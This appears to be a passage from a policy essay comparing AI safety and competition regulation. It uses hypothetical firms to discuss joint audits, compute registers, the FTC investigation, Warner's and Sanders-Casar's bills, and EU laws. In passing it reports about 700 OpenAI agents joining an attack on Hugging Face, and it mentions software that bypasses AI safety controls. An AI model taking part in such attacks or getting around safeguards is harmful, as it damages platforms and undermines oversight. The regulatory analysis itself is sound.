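One team of auditors could check both Alder's protections against catastrophe and its treatment of people's data. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the safety half of such an audit. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as under Amodei's plan, and apply a government scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would have six months to publish the scale, which does not cover privacy or discrimination.

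A joint team would often need the same records for both jobs. An examiner who searches Alder's user logs for signs of weapons work can also find out whether Alder trains its models on those logs without permission. Every covered developer could pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors, to avoid the conflict of interest that Duflo and her colleagues found in Gujarat.

The logs also create the main conflict. A safety auditor might want Alder to keep users' conversations for two years so that investigators could trace someone who had planned an attack, while a privacy auditor would want Alder to delete them when a user asks. If the law didn't settle this, Alder would probably obey whichever requirement carried the larger fine. The GDPR lets a company keep data that another law requires it to keep, so a legislature could set a fixed retention period and limit who may read the logs.

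A joint audit of Alder would also miss most discrimination in hiring. Alder doesn't know which applicants an employer's software rejects, so someone would still have to audit the employer or its vendor.

### Counting chips for two purposes

Competition authorities and safety regulators could both measure companies by their computing power. Belfield (2023) makes this case for competition authorities in *Compute and Antitrust*. Talent and data are hard to compare between companies, but chips are physical objects that an authority can count and order a company to share or transfer. The paper does not discuss safety oversight, but compute thresholds already use a closely related measure, so one official register of who owns and uses AI chips could serve both purposes.

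Suppose the register showed that Northcloud's own model team used 20% of frontier computing, Alder 10%, Birch 10%, and two other developers 30% each. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be 2,400. If Northcloud bought the rest of Alder, the index would rise to 2,800. Under America's 2023 merger guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800, as this one would. A register that listed only chip owners would show no change, because Alder rents all its chips from Northcloud.

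Belfield's main example is Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm, the British company whose processor designs many chipmakers license. Nvidia promised to keep Arm a neutral supplier, but the European Commission found its promises inadequate. American and British regulators also opposed the deal, and Nvidia gave up. Nvidia now makes a similar promise about Hugging Face.

Merger control is based on a company's share of computing, however, while safety rules are based on the total it uses. If Alder's computing triples in a year while the industry's quadruples, Alder's share falls by a quarter even though it can train a much more capable model. The remedies can also conflict. Belfield suggests that an authority could split a cloud provider into two companies with similar data centres, or give competitors access to equipment and chips. A safety regulator would then have another company to inspect,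 and there might be another laboratory competing to develop advanced AI.

Collecting the figures could harm competition. To tell the regulator when Birch starts a very large training run, Northcloud has to monitor Birch's computing use, and as Birch's competitor it could exploit that information. The law would have to keep these reports from Northcloud's model team, and the regulator could not publish details that would let rivals track one another.

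### One agency: the FTC's investigation

The FTC already enforces both competition and consumer protection law, and it has ordered companies to delete models. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

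Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are orders to produce evidence before any lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, says each ran to more than 50 pages. The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also planned to make senior executives testify about their products and to send demands to outside organisations.

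The investigation only partly tests the one-agency design because it does not cover competition. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts the investigation with the agency's 2024 study of the cloud partnerships. If Alder were a target, the FTC would ask about its model's behaviour and its advertising but not about Northcloud's 20% stake.

Still, the investigation shows how consumer law could strengthen threshold rules. SB 53 makes Alder publish a safety framework. If Alder falsely tells customers that it isolates dangerous models during tests, the FTC may be able to treat the claim as deception without any new AI law. Alder might respond by promising less. A minimum federal standard for frameworks, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would limit how much it could weaken its commitments.

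The FTC's ordinary powers do not extend much further. To prove a practice unfair, the agency must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. That standard is much better suited to a chatbot that harms its users than to a model that might help someone start an epidemic. The FTC also has no system for testing models before release.

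Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also includes METR, the non-profit evaluator. Evaluators have some of the best evidence about what went wrong inside the laboratories. But a laboratory that expects its evaluator's notes to reach a prosecutor may show the evaluator less, at least where no law requires full access.

A combined agency would also hold a lot of power over each company. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. Northcloud might hesitate to fight the agency over a merger if the same officials were deciding whether to punish Alder for a security incident. The FTC also has its own political aims. According to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires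 d'IA*, an unnamed senior FTC official told the New York Post that the United States must win the race to superintelligence and that the agency was not telling the laboratories to stop.

### Warner's package

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a set of AI bills in July 2026. *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists "promoting competition and safety" as one of its four priorities. The safety part would require government tests of the most advanced models, through a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls.

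The competition part is the AI AGENT Act, which Crowell & Moring say would let verified AI agents use major online platforms on behalf of consumers. Another bill would make data centres disclose their energy and water use and meet efficiency standards to qualify for tax benefits.

Under the package, Alder would have to put its model through the government's tests, but its shopping or travel agent could then work on platforms whose owners would rather promote their own agents. Congress should not require platforms to admit an agent until its model has passed the relevant tests. After about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform could reasonably object to a right of entry that depended only on knowing whose agent it was.

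The ban on bypass software might also obstruct safety work, depending on its wording, because researchers need such software to test open-weight models with their trained refusals removed.

Warner has since concentrated on safety. On 24 September he planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring tests before release, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). In October he introduced another safety bill with two Democratic colleagues. This is an early sign that in a package of separate bills, the safety bills may move first, leaving the competition bills behind.

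### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Developers would then submit plans before building an advanced model and get approval before releasing it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

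In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar list penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty", or dissolution by a court, for companies. They compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill's politics come from the campaign against corporate power, but nearly all its tools are threshold tools. Its summary contains no rules on mergers, prices or access. Sanders has put his economic ideas in separate bills, including the June stock tax and a March proposal to halt data centre construction until Congress has protected the public from AI's dangers.

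Alder's model might be illegal under the bill however carefully the company restricted it, because Crowell & Moring say that the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secure computer systems without authorisation. If Alder kept the model and a court dissolved the company, Northcloud would lose its investment, but its own model would have one fewer competitor. The bill's summary doesn't say what would happen to Alder's customers, staff or chips, which a competition authority would want to know first.

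The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and it would probably face a veto in the next Congress. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill.

### Europe's parallel laws

The European Union has most of both toolkits in force, but in separate laws. Here is how four of those laws would apply to the imagined companies if they did business in Europe.

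| Law | Company | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Alder | A general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations | Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | European Commission |
| GDPR | Alder and Northcloud | Handling personal data | Answer requests for access, deletion and objection | National data protection authorities |
| Digital Markets Act | Northcloud, if the Commission designates its cloud service | Size and importance as a gateway between businesses and users | Not use Birch's private business data to compete with Birch | European Commission |
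| Data Act | Northcloud | Selling cloud services | Help customers move to another provider | National authorities |

This system applies to both the laboratory and its investor, which no American law does. It also avoids the clash between open access and customer screening, mainly because the Digital Markets Act, which covers services such as search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, does not list AI models. Alder could therefore restrict its hacking model to vetted customers without breaking an access rule. If Northcloud bought Alder and built the model into a designated service, the conflict could return.

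Sharing search data creates a similar clash between competition and privacy. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search and click data with rival search engines after anonymising any personal data. The more thoroughly Google anonymises the data, the less useful it is to rivals. In October 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board published draft joint guidelines on how the act fits with the GDPR, more than two years after the act began to apply.

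European courts have also worked out how one regulator can use a law that another enforces. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining people's data from its different services and other websites without their consent. Facebook argued that the authority had no jurisdiction over privacy. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider a breach of the GDPR when it decides whether a company has abused its dominance, but that it must consult the privacy regulators and can't contradict their decisions.

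Keeping the regulators separate seems better than merging them into a single agency, because each keeps its expertise and can check the other. There is no equally clear rule for AI safety. The AI Act requires national authorities that supervise AI systems to send competition authorities any useful information each year, but it doesn't specify who decides whether one official's safety order would strengthen a monopoly that another is trying to weaken.

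### Why each side resists

Supporters of competition and rights tools have good reasons to distrust combining the two agendas. If one bill contains both sets of duties, companies can offer to accept safety audits in exchange for an antitrust exemption or the end of state privacy laws, and people rejected by biased software will have little say in the deal. The June draft of the federal bill was roughly this kind of trade. A combined agency could also spend most of its money testing for disasters that the AI Now Institute considers speculative, while complaints about hiring software waited.

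Supporters of threshold tools worry about votes and delay. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Adding rules on ownership or pricing would probably lose it Republican support, which it will still need in the Senate after the midterms. Some safety groups resist broad measures even when they deal only with safety. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but did not endorse their ban, saying a "more measured approach" was necessary.

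These supporters also disagree with part of the other agenda on substance, since equal access to chips could add another laboratory to the race.

The objections are strongest against a single combined statute and much weaker against a few narrow rules where the laws already overlap. Such rules could cover how long a developer may keep user logs, what a cloud company may do with reports about its customers, and which safety reasons justify refusing to deal with a rival. Each side could support them without giving up its own bill, but neither has much reason to use its limited influence on them.
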